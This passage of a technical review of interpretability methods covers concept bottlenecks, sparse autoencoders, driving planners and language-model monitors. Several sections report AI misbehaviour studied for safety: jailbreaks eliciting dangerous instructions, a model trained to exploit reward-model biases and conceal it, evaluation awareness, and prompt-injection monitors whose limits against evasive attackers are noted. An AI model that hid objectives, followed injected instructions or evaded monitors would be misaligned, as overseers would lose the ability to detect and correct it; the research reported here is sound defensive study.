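|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics), 4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, 8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics), 4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, 8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| ARC-C (science questions), 4B | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-C, 8B | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

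On MATH-500, the smaller model kept more than half of its gain when the message was about a different problem, so that part of the gain did not come from the sender's work on the question being asked. Someone who looked only at the benchmark score would have attributed the whole gain to communication.

The smaller model's GSM8K result is harder to interpret. The real message beat the wrong one by 5.17 points, but the receiver did slightly better with no message than with the real one. The wrong message was probably misleading, so part of the real message's apparent advantage was that it did less harm. A separate sender was also unnecessary, since the receiver's own message did about as well.

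The samples were small, with 40 to 100 questions per model and test. The 6.67 points on MATH-500 amount to four questions out of 60, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.42 to 12.50. All the intervals for ARC-C include zero.

Zhang and Emu also specify checks that any replacement test can adopt. Replacing a wrong message with the real one must restore the original result exactly, and replacing messages must have no effect if the receiver can't access them. A failed check points to a fault in the test itself, such as information reaching the receiver by another path.

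### Facts that change a car's path

An input can also influence a decoder without making it perform better. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, 2026) studied Drive-JEPA, a planner that proposes 32 paths from camera images and scores them. The study kept the planner frozen and used a separate vision language model to list facts about each scene, such as a red light or the free distance ahead. Learned components then received these facts alongside the planner's own information.

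One component, a re-ranker, learned to choose among the 32 paths. It clearly responded to the facts, because when the researchers removed them, it changed its choice in more than a third of the frames of a difficult simulated test. But its score on a measure that combines safety, progress and comfort was 35.5 with the facts and 36.7 without them, and its chosen path agreed with the fact sheet in only about half of the frames. A retrained version of the planner's own output stage scored 39.4 with the facts and 40.8 without. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Both components also scored lower than the untouched planner, which scored 41.2, so a better design might still benefit from the facts.

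Jain and colleagues also tried a fixed rule that removed any path contradicting the facts, which raised the score to 43.6. When the facts came from a different scene, the score was 3.5 points lower, at about 40.1. This is worse than using no facts, so facts from a different scene are a poor baseline, as the wrong messages were.

A better control switched to the planner's next-best path in the same frames that the rule changed, without using any facts. The rule beat this control by 2.0 points (interval −0.1 to 4.2), so much of its gain may have come from abandoning the planner's first choice in those frames, regardless of the facts. When the rule used exact facts from maps and annotations, it beat the matching control by 3.6 points (interval 1.7 to 5.6). Accurate facts can apparently help, but the experiment doesn't show that the language model's facts did.

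Unlike the learned components, the rule makes each change traceable to a stated fact. However, the simulator confirmed the stated fact in only 40% of the 1,221 frames the rule changed.

### What a positive or negative result supports

| Test | If positive | If negative |
|---|---|---|
| Probe that clearly beats a suitable control task | The code contains the property in a form this probe can read. The decoder may still ignore it. | This probe couldn't read the property, but another might. |
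| Replacing the whole code | Something that differs between the codes affects the output. | The differences between the codes had no effect on the outputs tested. |
| Removing a direction | The output depends on that direction, if removing equally many random directions does less. | The decoder doesn't need that direction, or it has the same information elsewhere. |
| Exchanging one property | The decoder responds to that property, if the new code looks natural and nothing else changed. | The decoder doesn't use the property in the form and place tested. |
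| Scoring the task with right, wrong and no content | The right content improves the output, if it beats both no content and a matched change made without it. | The content doesn't measurably help, but it may still change the output. |

The number of trials also limits what a negative result can show. Suppose 300 exchanges of accent, on randomly chosen recordings, all leave a model's advice unchanged. If exchanging accent changed the advice for 1% of such recordings, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no change in 300 trials (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). A rate much above 1% is therefore unlikely for recordings of that kind, but the test can't rule out a rarer effect or one that appears only in a different kind of recording.

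## Sparse features and written descriptions of the code

Probes and exchanges test only properties that someone has already named. An auditor who never thinks of bus lanes won't learn from them whether a driving system's code contains bus lanes. Three newer tools generate candidate properties. Each is an encoder-decoder pair trained on vectors from another, frozen network, with a bottleneck that a person can inspect.

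| Tool | Input | Bottleneck | Training objective | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | One internal vector | A few active features from a large learned set | Rebuild the vector | The rebuilt vector |
| Predictive Concept Decoder | The vectors for a stretch of text | 16 active concepts per token | Predict the text that follows, then answer questions | An answer in words |
| Natural language autoencoder | One internal vector | A written description | Rebuild the vector | The rebuilt vector |

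Little of the evidence concerns an encoder's output. Two driving studies from 2026 trained sparse autoencoders on a planner's internal state after the planner had combined the camera images with other inputs. Tests of the other two tools used only activations from inside language models processing text.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Neural networks seem to store more properties than a vector has coordinates by giving the properties overlapping directions. A single coordinate then responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate directions:

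z = ReLU(TopK(Wx, k)), x̂ = Dz

The matrix W gives each feature a score for the vector x. TopK sets all but the k highest scores to zero, and ReLU sets any negative scores to zero. Each column of D is one feature's direction, so the rebuilt vector x̂ is a weighted sum of at most k directions. Training adjusts W and D to reduce ‖x − x̂‖².

Suppose x has two coordinates and there are three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). W scores each feature by the dot product of x with that feature's direction. For x = (0.5, 0.9), the scores are 0.5, 0.9 and 1.02. With k = 1, only the third feature stays active, and x̂ is 1.02 × (0.6, 0.8) ≈ (0.61, 0.82), which is 0.14 away from x.

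In the earlier driving example, rotating the code made speed and distance unreadable. Rotation would not hinder this tool, because W and D can compensate for it and give the same features. But training doesn't name the features, so researchers usually look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and guess what those inputs have in common, and some features fit no description.

### Sparse features in a driving planner

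*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) studies a planner that uses one front camera. A frozen image encoder and a small trained adapter turn each image into 1,024 vectors. The planner starts from a single query vector, computed from the car's recent motion and its intended route (left, right or straight). Four transformer blocks add information from the image to this query. The planner then uses the updated query to propose 50 paths and choose one.

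The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the query after each block and analysed the features from the last one. They grouped features that tended to be active in the same scenes, which gave four clusters. To identify the intended route, they assigned each scene to its most active cluster and each cluster to its most common route. This was correct in 98.3% of scenes overall, including 99.8% for driving straight, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns.

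This result is less impressive than it looks, because the planner had received the route as an input, so the features recovered information already in the query. The accuracies also imply that always answering "straight" would have been correct for roughly 78–89% of the scenes. The clusters separated slow from fast straight driving, but the query had also received the car's recent motion.

Gagvani and colleagues therefore measured how much the features depend on the image. They combined 9,000 images with three routes and two motion histories and divided the variation in the features among these inputs. The image alone accounted for 14.3%, and its interactions with the other inputs for another 18.5%. The remaining variation, about two-thirds of the total, did not involve the image.

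They also edited images while keeping the route and motion fixed. Changing a green light to red shifted a small set of features and made the planner stop. They then amplified each feature directly and reran the planner to test whether such features cause braking. The effect on braking had the same sign as the feature's response to the edit in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance. The correlation between the two was 0.172, so one explains about 3% of the variation in the other. A feature's response to an edit is therefore a poor predictor of how amplifying that feature will affect braking.

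Finally, the researchers used the features to correct the planner's choice among its 50 paths, which gave a 3.44% reduction in the average distance from the path actually driven. The same correction trained on the raw query achieved 80% of that gain, so most of the useful information was available without the sparse features.

### Removing three features

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, trained sparse autoencoders on two other planners, GTRS and iPAD, using the vector that each planner computes for a proposed path just before scoring it. For GTRS they chose an autoencoder with 256 features, 64 of them active at a time, and ran the planner on the vectors it rebuilt.

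The rebuilt vectors preserved 99.5% of the variance in the originals, yet the planner's overall driving score fell from 0.524 to 0.496. A larger autoencoder preserved slightly less variance (99.2%) but raised the score to 0.552, above the original. Reconstruction accuracy was therefore a poor predictor of how well the planner would do with the rebuilt vectors.

Motzkus and Bernhard then looked for features that might be causing mistakes. They picked one that lowered several of the planner's scores and two that were closely correlated with it, and set all three to zero:

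| Measure (higher is better) | All features | Three features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying in the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The edited planner also beat the original planner without an autoencoder (0.524), but it made less progress, apparently because it became more cautious. Removing three randomly chosen features would show how much of the gain was specific to these three. The researchers selected them for their effect on the scores and did not say what they represented, so the experiment is stronger evidence that sparse features can help change a planner than that they can help interpret one.

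Features that responded to a car ahead also affected the planner's traffic-light score, probably because cars often stop ahead at lights. In iPAD, removing the rear camera's images changed no feature, which suggests that the planner did not use that camera.

### Answering questions from a list of concepts

A person with a list of active features still has to work out what they imply. A Predictive Concept Decoder gives the list to a language model, which uses it to answer questions. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) built one for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model.

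The encoder reads the vector a at each token from a middle layer and computes

a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc · a + b)

The encoder keeps 16 of 32,768 concepts and turns them back into a vector. The decoder, a copy of Llama with small trainable additions, receives this vector but never the original ones. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer.

Training has two stages:

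1. The researchers split web text into three segments of 16 tokens. Llama processes the first two, the encoder compresses the vectors for the second, and the decoder predicts the third. The prediction errors train both networks.
2. They freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what Llama has assumed about a user, such as the user's job.

Huang and colleagues compared this system with LatentQA, a similar decoder that receives the full vectors, and with asking Llama directly. In one test, they used tricks known as jailbreaks to make Llama give dangerous instructions, then asked each system what Llama was thinking about and counted the answers that identified the harmful request. When the request was disguised as part of a dream, the concept decoder identified it about 50% of the time, while every other method did so less than 30% of the time. When the researchers added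 concepts to Llama's vectors, the concept decoder also named them more often than LatentQA did.

In two other tests, the most accurate answers came from the version without a bottleneck, which gives a person no list of concepts to check. On a jailbreak called "3 Words", giving the decoder the full vectors more than tripled its success. This version was also the best at detecting that Llama had used a secret hint to answer a mathematics question, with LatentQA close behind.

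The list is also longer than "16 concepts" suggests. Each token has its own 16, so a passage of 16 tokens can have 256 entries. Researchers have to describe the concepts automatically, and the descriptions may not match how the decoder uses them. In one example, Llama assumed that a user asking about hormones was male, and two relevant concepts were described as the names "Jeff" and "Luis". Somebody checking the list might dismiss them as noise, although they helped the decoder to answer "male".

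A concept can seem to confirm the decoder's answer when it is active for another reason. When Llama refused harmful requests, the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability about half the time, and a concept related to legal contexts was among the most active in 48 of 50 cases. But the description of that concept also included full stops, and the example request ends with one, which may be why the concept was active. Running the same check on harmless requests would show whether the concept is related to refusals.

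A second case has better support. Llama often outputs that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and date-related concepts were highly active in more than 90% of such comparisons. Earlier work had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the error.

More training raised the score for how well the concepts' descriptions predicted their activity, but the score started to level off past 100 million tokens, and ordinary sparse autoencoders with 50 active features overtook it. Joint training still mattered for the decoder's answers. When Huang and colleagues replaced the encoder with a frozen sparse autoencoder, the decoder did poorly on questions about users. The concepts that suit a decoder best may not be the easiest for a person to interpret.

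### Describing a vector in words

A natural language autoencoder replaces the list of features with a short text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds one from two copies of the language model under study. The describer receives a vector h in place of one word in its prompt and writes a text t of up to about 500 tokens. The rebuilder, a copy without the later layers, receives only the text and outputs a vector ĥ(t). Training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ(t)‖².

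Gradients can't pass through the choice of words, so the describer is trained with reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same vector, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. A penalty discourages it from drifting far from its initial way of writing.

The describer's initial way of writing comes from another model, Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers asked Claude to read passages of text and guess what a language model would be representing at the end of each one. They trained the describer to produce these guesses from the vectors, and the rebuilder to produce the vectors from the guesses.

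They report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of h from its mean)

If vectors lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the average squared error is 0.15, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.7. A decoder that ignored the text and always produced the mean would score 0. The first stage of training reached 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to 0.6–0.8 on three Claude models. That leaves 20–40% of the variation unexplained, far more than the 0.5% that was enough to change the driving score in GTRS.

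The researchers used a rhyme to test whether the descriptions relate to what the model does. Claude Opus 4.6 usually completed a couplet about grabbing a carrot with "rabbit", and the description of the vector at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words throughout the description to fit "mouse", rebuilt a vector from each version of the text, and added the difference to the model's vector. The rhyme changed to fit the edit about half the time. But replacing the model's vector with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect in this model, so a rebuilt vector can't always replace the original.

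### An auditing game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions help in investigating a model. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained partly on documents about an invented study of biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of those biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An automated auditor had to find the common cause of these behaviors.

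According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an auditor without access to the training data succeeded in only 12–15% of attempts with the tool, compared with less than 3% with other tools. When the auditor could search the initial training text, it often found the invented study on its own, and the descriptions did not help.

The test also gave the tool an advantage, because the researchers made the describer from the altered model. The describer's weights therefore contained knowledge of the invented study, and a description that mentioned the study may have drawn on this knowledge as well as on the vector. The descriptions also depended on the choice of layer, and those from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them.

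Claims about what a model represents are hard to verify, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether such claims change when the situation changes. For each response, they described the vectors at 50 random tokens and checked whether any description mentioned that the model was being tested. They report that this happened on 26% of problems from a well-known coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations. This supports using the rates for comparisons, but they caution that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

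The tool is limited to small samples because its descriptions require so many tokens. Describing 10,000 vectors at 500 tokens each takes 5 million tokens of output, and the researchers consider longer transcripts impractical. Describing the 576 image vectors of the church tower would take 288,000 tokens.

### A shared wording that misleads

Like any jointly trained encoder and decoder, the describer and the rebuilder could develop a private code. In early runs without the first training stage, some descriptions turned into garbled text while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not see this in later runs, but they think it would probably happen with enough training.

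They looked for information hidden in the wording by changing the descriptions before rebuilding from them. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Shortening them to a few sentences lowered it much more, but shortening also removes ordinary content.

These tests would detect a signal in word order or punctuation, but they could easily miss a false statement that both networks use consistently. Suppose the describer writes "violin" whenever the text is about drums, and the rebuilder has learned to produce a drum vector from "violin". The rebuilder would produce that vector just as well from the French word for violin, so the FVE would stay high even though the description misled the reader every time.

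The descriptions contain many false statements, including invented quotations. For a text on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. On average, deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

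Independent researchers tested how far the initial guesses determine the result. They used the released training code on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For one version, they asked Claude to make its initial statements about each text false. Another model then judged the claims in the descriptions, with partial credit:

| Initial statements | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after | Correct claims before | Correct claims after |
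|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two versions rebuilt the vectors almost equally well, even though nearly everything the second one wrote was false, so a high FVE is weak evidence that a description is true. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary version less accurate, whereas the rate of false claims in Anthropic's models stayed roughly constant.

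One explanation is that the false descriptions usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly. A version trained only on the final paragraph of each guess, which describes that last word, reached an FVE of 0.67, so most of the score may come from a small part of the description. The false statements may also have varied with the text in a regular way that the rebuilder could learn, as in the violin example.

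In another, more encouraging experiment, they added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every initial guess, and it disappeared from the descriptions within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. A sentence that is the same in every description gives the rebuilder no information and uses up limited space. Training can therefore remove irrelevant statements, but it is less likely to correct a false one that helps reconstruction.

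The experiments used one small model and a fifth of the documents in the original set-up. Larger models may do better. The researchers report that 64% of thematic claims in the descriptions for Claude Opus 4.6 were correct, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. Yet that model's FVE was only 0.61, lower than either score for Qwen.

An auditor who applied such a tool to an image encoder could check each claim against the image. The clearest test would use random details, as in the earlier control for guessing. Claims about how the decoder will use the code can't be checked against the image.

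### Detecting an attack or the decision to follow it

Monitors that read internal vectors at run time can also mislead by detecting a situation that often precedes a harmful action but not whether the action will follow. Sinha (2026) tested this in *Exposure Is Not Commitment* on language models that use tools such as email and calendars. In AgentDojo, a benchmark for such systems, an attacker hides an instruction in the material the model reads. For example, a user asks when their next yoga class is, and the calendar contains an instruction to send an email first.

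Sinha separated exposure, which means that the hidden instruction is present, from commitment, which means that the model goes on to make the unsafe tool call. The main test had 280 cases with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

- In 40 cases there was no attack.
- In 99 cases there was an attack, but the model did not make the unsafe call.
- In 141 cases there was an attack and the model made the unsafe call.

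Each case had three steps, and any unsafe call came in the third. Sinha trained a simple probe to separate the unsafe cases from all the others. The probe raised an alarm before the call in all 141 unsafe cases, but it also raised an alarm in all 99 cases where the model ignored the attack and in 18 of the 40 cases without an attack.

Sinha scored the monitors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing would give 0.5. The first column of figures compares attacked but safe cases with unattacked ones. The second compares unsafe with safe cases among the attacked ones, using only the steps before the call.

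| Monitor and training cases | Detects the attack | Predicts the unsafe call |
|---|---|---|
| Simple probe, unsafe against all others | 1.000 | 0.672 |
| Written descriptions, unsafe against all others | 0.817 | 0.556 |
| Simple probe, attacked cases only | – | 0.763 |
| Stronger linear probe, attacked cases only | – | 0.853 |
| Written descriptions, attacked cases only | – | 0.570 |
| Word counts from the visible text, attacked cases only | – | 0.855 |

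A single overall score can hide this problem. Suppose a monitor gives every case with an attack a score of 1 and every other case 0, so it predicts nothing about the model's decision. If a test compares unsafe cases, all of which contain an attack, with 90 safe cases without an attack and 10 where the model ignored one, the monitor still gets a high AUROC of (90 + 10/2)/100 = 0.95.

Training only on attacked cases made the probes much better at predicting the decision, so the vectors contained relevant information. But a classifier that counted words in the visible text did about as well. When Sinha split the data so that no user task appeared in both the training and test sets, the stronger probe scored 0.795 and the word-count classifier scored 0.780. Access to internal vectors therefore gave little or no advantage in predicting the decision. It helped more with detecting the attack itself,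 and it could matter where a monitor can't see the text.

The written descriptions came from a natural language autoencoder for Qwen. They mentioned savings balances, trades and harvesting errors, none of which appeared in the yoga task or the hidden instructions. Using three descriptions per vector raised the score for predicting the unsafe call from 0.570 to 0.704, still well below the stronger probe's score. Asking Qwen to forecast its own behaviour gave a score of 0.615.

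The model also affects what a monitor learns from mixed cases. On Mistral-7B, the probe trained to separate unsafe cases from all others scored 0.835 for predicting the unsafe call but 0.282 for detecting attacks, so it tended to rank attacked cases below clean ones. On OLMo-2-7B, it did both fairly well, scoring 0.785 for predicting the call and 0.957 for detecting attacks. Training on attacked cases alone gave scores for predicting the call of 0.896 on Mistral-7B and 0.912 on OLMo-2-7B.

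The linear probe that scored higher on the main test fell to 0.572 on four attack styles absent from its training data, while the simple one scored 0.756. These tests included only 33 unsafe cases, and all the results come from one benchmark. None of the attackers tried to evade the monitor, so the scores may overstate how well it would work against an attacker who knows about it.

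## Training the encoder to use named concepts or readable symbols

Developers who know in advance which properties matter can label them in the training data and train the encoder to predict them, rather than using probes, sparse features or written descriptions to interpret the code after training. In a concept bottleneck model, the code is a list of scores, one for each named concept, and the decoder receives only this list. A model that identifies birds might score "wing is striped" and "beak is hooked" and predict the species from those scores. Like the speed label in the driving example, these labels make a rotated code less likely.

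### Independent, sequential and joint training

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built such models from ordinary image classifiers. They resized one layer to have one unit per concept and added a loss for the concept labels. Each training example has an input x, true concepts c and a target y. They compared three ways to train the encoder E and the decoder D:

- Independent: E learns to predict c from x, and D learns to predict y from the true c. D receives E's scores only at test time.
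- Sequential: E learns to predict c first. D then learns to predict y from E's scores while E stays frozen.
- Joint: both networks learn at once, with the loss

ℓ_task(D(E(x)), y) + λ · Σⱼ ℓ_concept(Eⱼ(x), cⱼ)

The weight λ sets how much concept errors count. As λ approaches 0, the model becomes an ordinary classifier, and as λ grows, the result approaches sequential training. Only joint training lets the decoder's errors change the encoder.

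In one task, the models graded arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs. In the other, they identified 200 bird species using 112 attributes.

| Training | X-rays, typical error in grade (RMSE) | Birds, wrong species | Birds, wrong attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
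| Ordinary classifier | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% (linear probe) |

These are 2020 models, so the comparison between rows matters more than the error rates. On the X-rays, the three methods had similar error rates and did at least as well as the ordinary classifier. On the birds, joint training had the lowest error of the three and closed most of the gap to the ordinary classifier. A probe trained afterwards made about three times as many mistakes about a bird's attributes as the concept scores did.

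The concepts also helped when backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues gave each species its own type of background in training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary classifier got 62.7% of the birds wrong, compared with 48–50% for the concept models.

### How 0.91 and 0.94 can mean different things

Joint training can adjust the concepts to suit the task in ways that make their scores misleading. Suppose two species both have striped wings, and the encoder scores "wing is striped" at 0.91 for the first and 0.94 for the second. A person reads both scores as "yes", and both count as correct. But the decoder can tell the species apart by putting a threshold at 0.925. The score then contains information about the species beyond whether the wing is striped, which is called leakage.

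This can lower the joint loss. With the usual logarithmic loss, a score of 0.94 for a true concept gives a loss of −ln 0.94 ≈ 0.062, and a score of 0.91 gives 0.094. Lowering the score for the first species therefore adds 0.032λ to the joint loss for each of its images, or about 0.0003 at λ = 0.01, the value Koh and colleagues used for birds. Telling two equally common species apart can lower the task loss by up to ln 2 ≈ 0.69. That reduction would still exceed the added concept loss at λ = 10, and at higher values the encoder could move the two scores closer together.

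The problem appears when someone corrects the scores. If a birdwatcher confirms the stripes and sets the score to 1, the decoder will choose the second species whichever bird is in the picture. Koh and colleagues saw a similar effect on the X-rays when they trained jointly with λ = 0.01. Replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error.

### Leakage without joint training

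*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) reports that Margeloiu and colleagues demonstrated leakage in joint training in 2021, and that Mahinpei and colleagues then found it in sequential training. The second result is more surprising, because in sequential training the encoder is trained without using the decoder's task.

Mahinpei and colleagues trained a model to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 3" and "is a 4". They removed every 3 and 4 from the data, so both concepts were always false. A decoder that relied on what the concepts mean would have done no better than chance, but the trained decoder was right about 69% of the time.

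Lockhart and colleagues explain this with artificial points in four clusters, at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is whether a point lies above a line. The clusters at −2 and 1 have one target label and those at −1 and 2 have the other, so knowing whether a point is above the line doesn't help predict its label. But a concept score also reflects how far a point is from the line. If the score were a standard logistic function of height, points with the first label would have scores near 0.12 and 0.73, and points with the second would have scores near 0.27 and 0.88. A decoder that received the scores predicted the label with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 49.5% for a decoder that received only whether each point was above the line.

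Freezing the encoder therefore stops the decoder from shaping the scores, but the decoder can still use information already in them. A decoder trained independently on true yes-or-no labels can't learn what the decimals in the scores mean, because it never sees decimals during training.

### Two measures of leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare what a predicted score ĉᵢ reveals about the target with what the true label cᵢ reveals. Their concepts-task leakage score is

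CTLᵢ = max(0, (I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)) / H(y))

For example, a dataset might contain four equally common species, two with striped wings and two with plain ones. Identifying the species takes 2 bits, and the true stripe label provides 1 bit. If the score also separates the two striped species, it provides 1.5 bits, so CTL is (1.5 − 1)/2 = 0.25.

Their second measure, interconcept leakage, detects scores that reveal too much about one another:

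ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

For example, it is above zero if the score for stripes drops slightly whenever the beak is hooked, even though stripes and hooked beaks occur independently.

Ordinary accuracy can miss leakage completely. On one set of simple images, two jointly trained models had perfect accuracy, to three decimal places, on both the concepts and the task. Parisini and colleagues then replaced all the predicted concept scores with the true concept values. The model trained with λ = 0.1 kept its task accuracy, while the one trained with λ = 0.01 lost 67 percentage points.

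Across eight datasets, the correlation between leakage and this kind of loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL, 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL, and −0.06 to 0.82 for an older measure. CTL's correlation was lowest on images of skin lesions, where it explained only about a quarter of the variation (0.49² ≈ 0.24). The comparison is also imperfect because a model can leak without losing accuracy when someone corrects its concepts.

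Some leakage could escape both measures. Suppose two scores each shift slightly up or down, in the same direction for one species and in opposite directions for another. Neither score alone identifies the species, and neither predicts the other over the two species combined, so both measures are zero. But a decoder can identify the species by comparing the scores.

Parisini and colleagues also used the measures to look for causes of leakage. Leakage was higher when λ was low and when the scores were unbounded numbers instead of probabilities. Removing concepts that the task needed increased it in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a linear decoder for a task that wasn't linear increased it in 7 of 9 comparisons. This is a problem because developers often choose linear decoders to make a model easier to explain. Raising λ never eliminated leakage, and values above about 10 worsened task performance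 or increased leakage again.

They recommend training a decoder on the true concept labels before building the full model. If even a flexible decoder does badly, the concepts don't contain enough information for the task, and joint training will then encourage leakage.

Concept embedding models give the decoder a vector for each concept, but a person reads only a single score for each. Parisini and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing up to 90% of the concepts from a bird classifier of this type left its accuracy essentially unchanged. The named scores are evidently only a small part of what that decoder receives.

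### A penalty on everything except the concept

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that the concept loss requires each score to contain all the information about its concept, but nothing stops the score from containing other information too. In the worst case, a single score could encode the whole image and still predict its concept perfectly.

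To test this, they left relevant properties out of the concepts. On the Shapes3D images, for instance, the task was to name an object's shape, and no concept described the colour of the floor or walls. They trained classifiers to predict the omitted properties, first from the true concepts alone and then from the concepts and the code together. They measured leakage as the share of the uncertainty about a property that the code removes beyond what the concepts remove.

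To address this, they penalize each internal score zⱼ by γ(zⱼ − tⱼ)². For a yes-or-no concept, the target tⱼ is 3 if the concept is true and −3 if it is false, whatever else the image shows. They also add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the scores. Probabilities of 0.91 and 0.94 correspond to scores of 2.31 and 2.75, so with this noise a decoder could use the stripes score to tell the two species apart only about 59% of the time.

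Each cell below gives leakage about the omitted properties, then task accuracy, both in percent. The last row shows a design that passes only yes-or-no concepts to the decoder.

| Model | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 35.0 / 100.0 | 45.5 / 100.0 | 19.8 / 72.1 | 3.8 / 77.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 28.1 / 99.9 | 18.1 / 100.0 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 3.8 / 77.6 |
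| Weak penalty | 10.7 / 92.7 | 2.5 / 100.0 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 3.4 / 78.3 |
| Strong penalty | 0.0 / 24.9 | 0.0 / 30.1 | 17.6 / 70.5 | 2.4 / 73.5 |
| Yes-or-no concepts | – / 24.2 | – / 29.7 | – / 68.9 | – / 75.5 |

On the first two datasets, which contain simple images of objects, the ordinary concept bottleneck was almost always right, while yes-or-no concepts gave less than 30% accuracy. Most of the ordinary bottleneck's success must therefore have come from leakage. The codes also contained information about properties irrelevant to the task. On Shapes3D, for example, the ordinary bottleneck removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about orientation.

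The strong penalty removed all the measured leakage on these two datasets, and accuracy fell to about the level reached with yes-or-no concepts. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the drop is not a flaw, because the predictions now rely less on unlabelled information. Their argument is reasonable for someone checking the model, but a user would still get wrong predictions at least two-thirds of the time. Adding the missing concepts would be better for both.

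The weak-penalty result on Shapes3D is a reason for caution about the leakage measure. Leakage was only 2.5%, yet accuracy stayed at 100%. One possible explanation is that the scores contained the object's shape, which is the answer. The measure would miss this because it covers only the omitted properties.

The penalty was much less effective on photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday images, the strong version reduced leakage only from 18.5% to 17.6% and lowered accuracy by 3.3 points.

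### Yes-or-no concepts, decision trees and human correction

Rounding each score to yes or no removes the decimals but lowers performance by 4.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on the birds. It also removes useful uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues built a set of points where the concept was impossible to determine for one of the two target labels, so the encoder's uncertainty was a clue to the label. A decoder given only yes or no scored 51.9%.

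To keep the uncertainty, they ran the encoder repeatedly with randomly chosen units switched off, rounded each result and gave the decoder the average. Accuracy rose to 95.2%. On the four clusters, where any success had to come from leakage, this method stayed at chance (49.7%). But the average is still a graded number, so it could leak on other data.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as anything the scores reveal about the target beyond the yes-or-no concepts. By that definition, the encoder's uncertainty is a leak too. They don't ban leakage but confine it to places where a person can inspect it:

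1. The encoder learns the concepts, and a decision tree learns to predict the target from the true yes-or-no labels.
2. At each endpoint of the tree, a second tree tries to separate the remaining cases with the probabilities of the concepts already used on that path.
3. If it succeeds, the extra information came from the probabilities, and the reduction in uncertainty measures the leakage in bits.

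In one case, the available concepts could not separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The second tree separated them by whether the probability of a solid breast pattern was below or above 70%. This resembles the 0.91 and 0.94 example, except that this case is real and a person can see the rule and decide whether to accept it.

The method loses a lot of accuracy when concepts are missing. With 45 bird attributes instead of 112, the tree without leakage identified 46.5% of the birds. Confined leakage raised this to 47.4%, and a sequentially trained model with unrestricted leakage reached 55.6%. A classifier without concepts reached 84.4%. The merged trees also become hard to inspect on large datasets.

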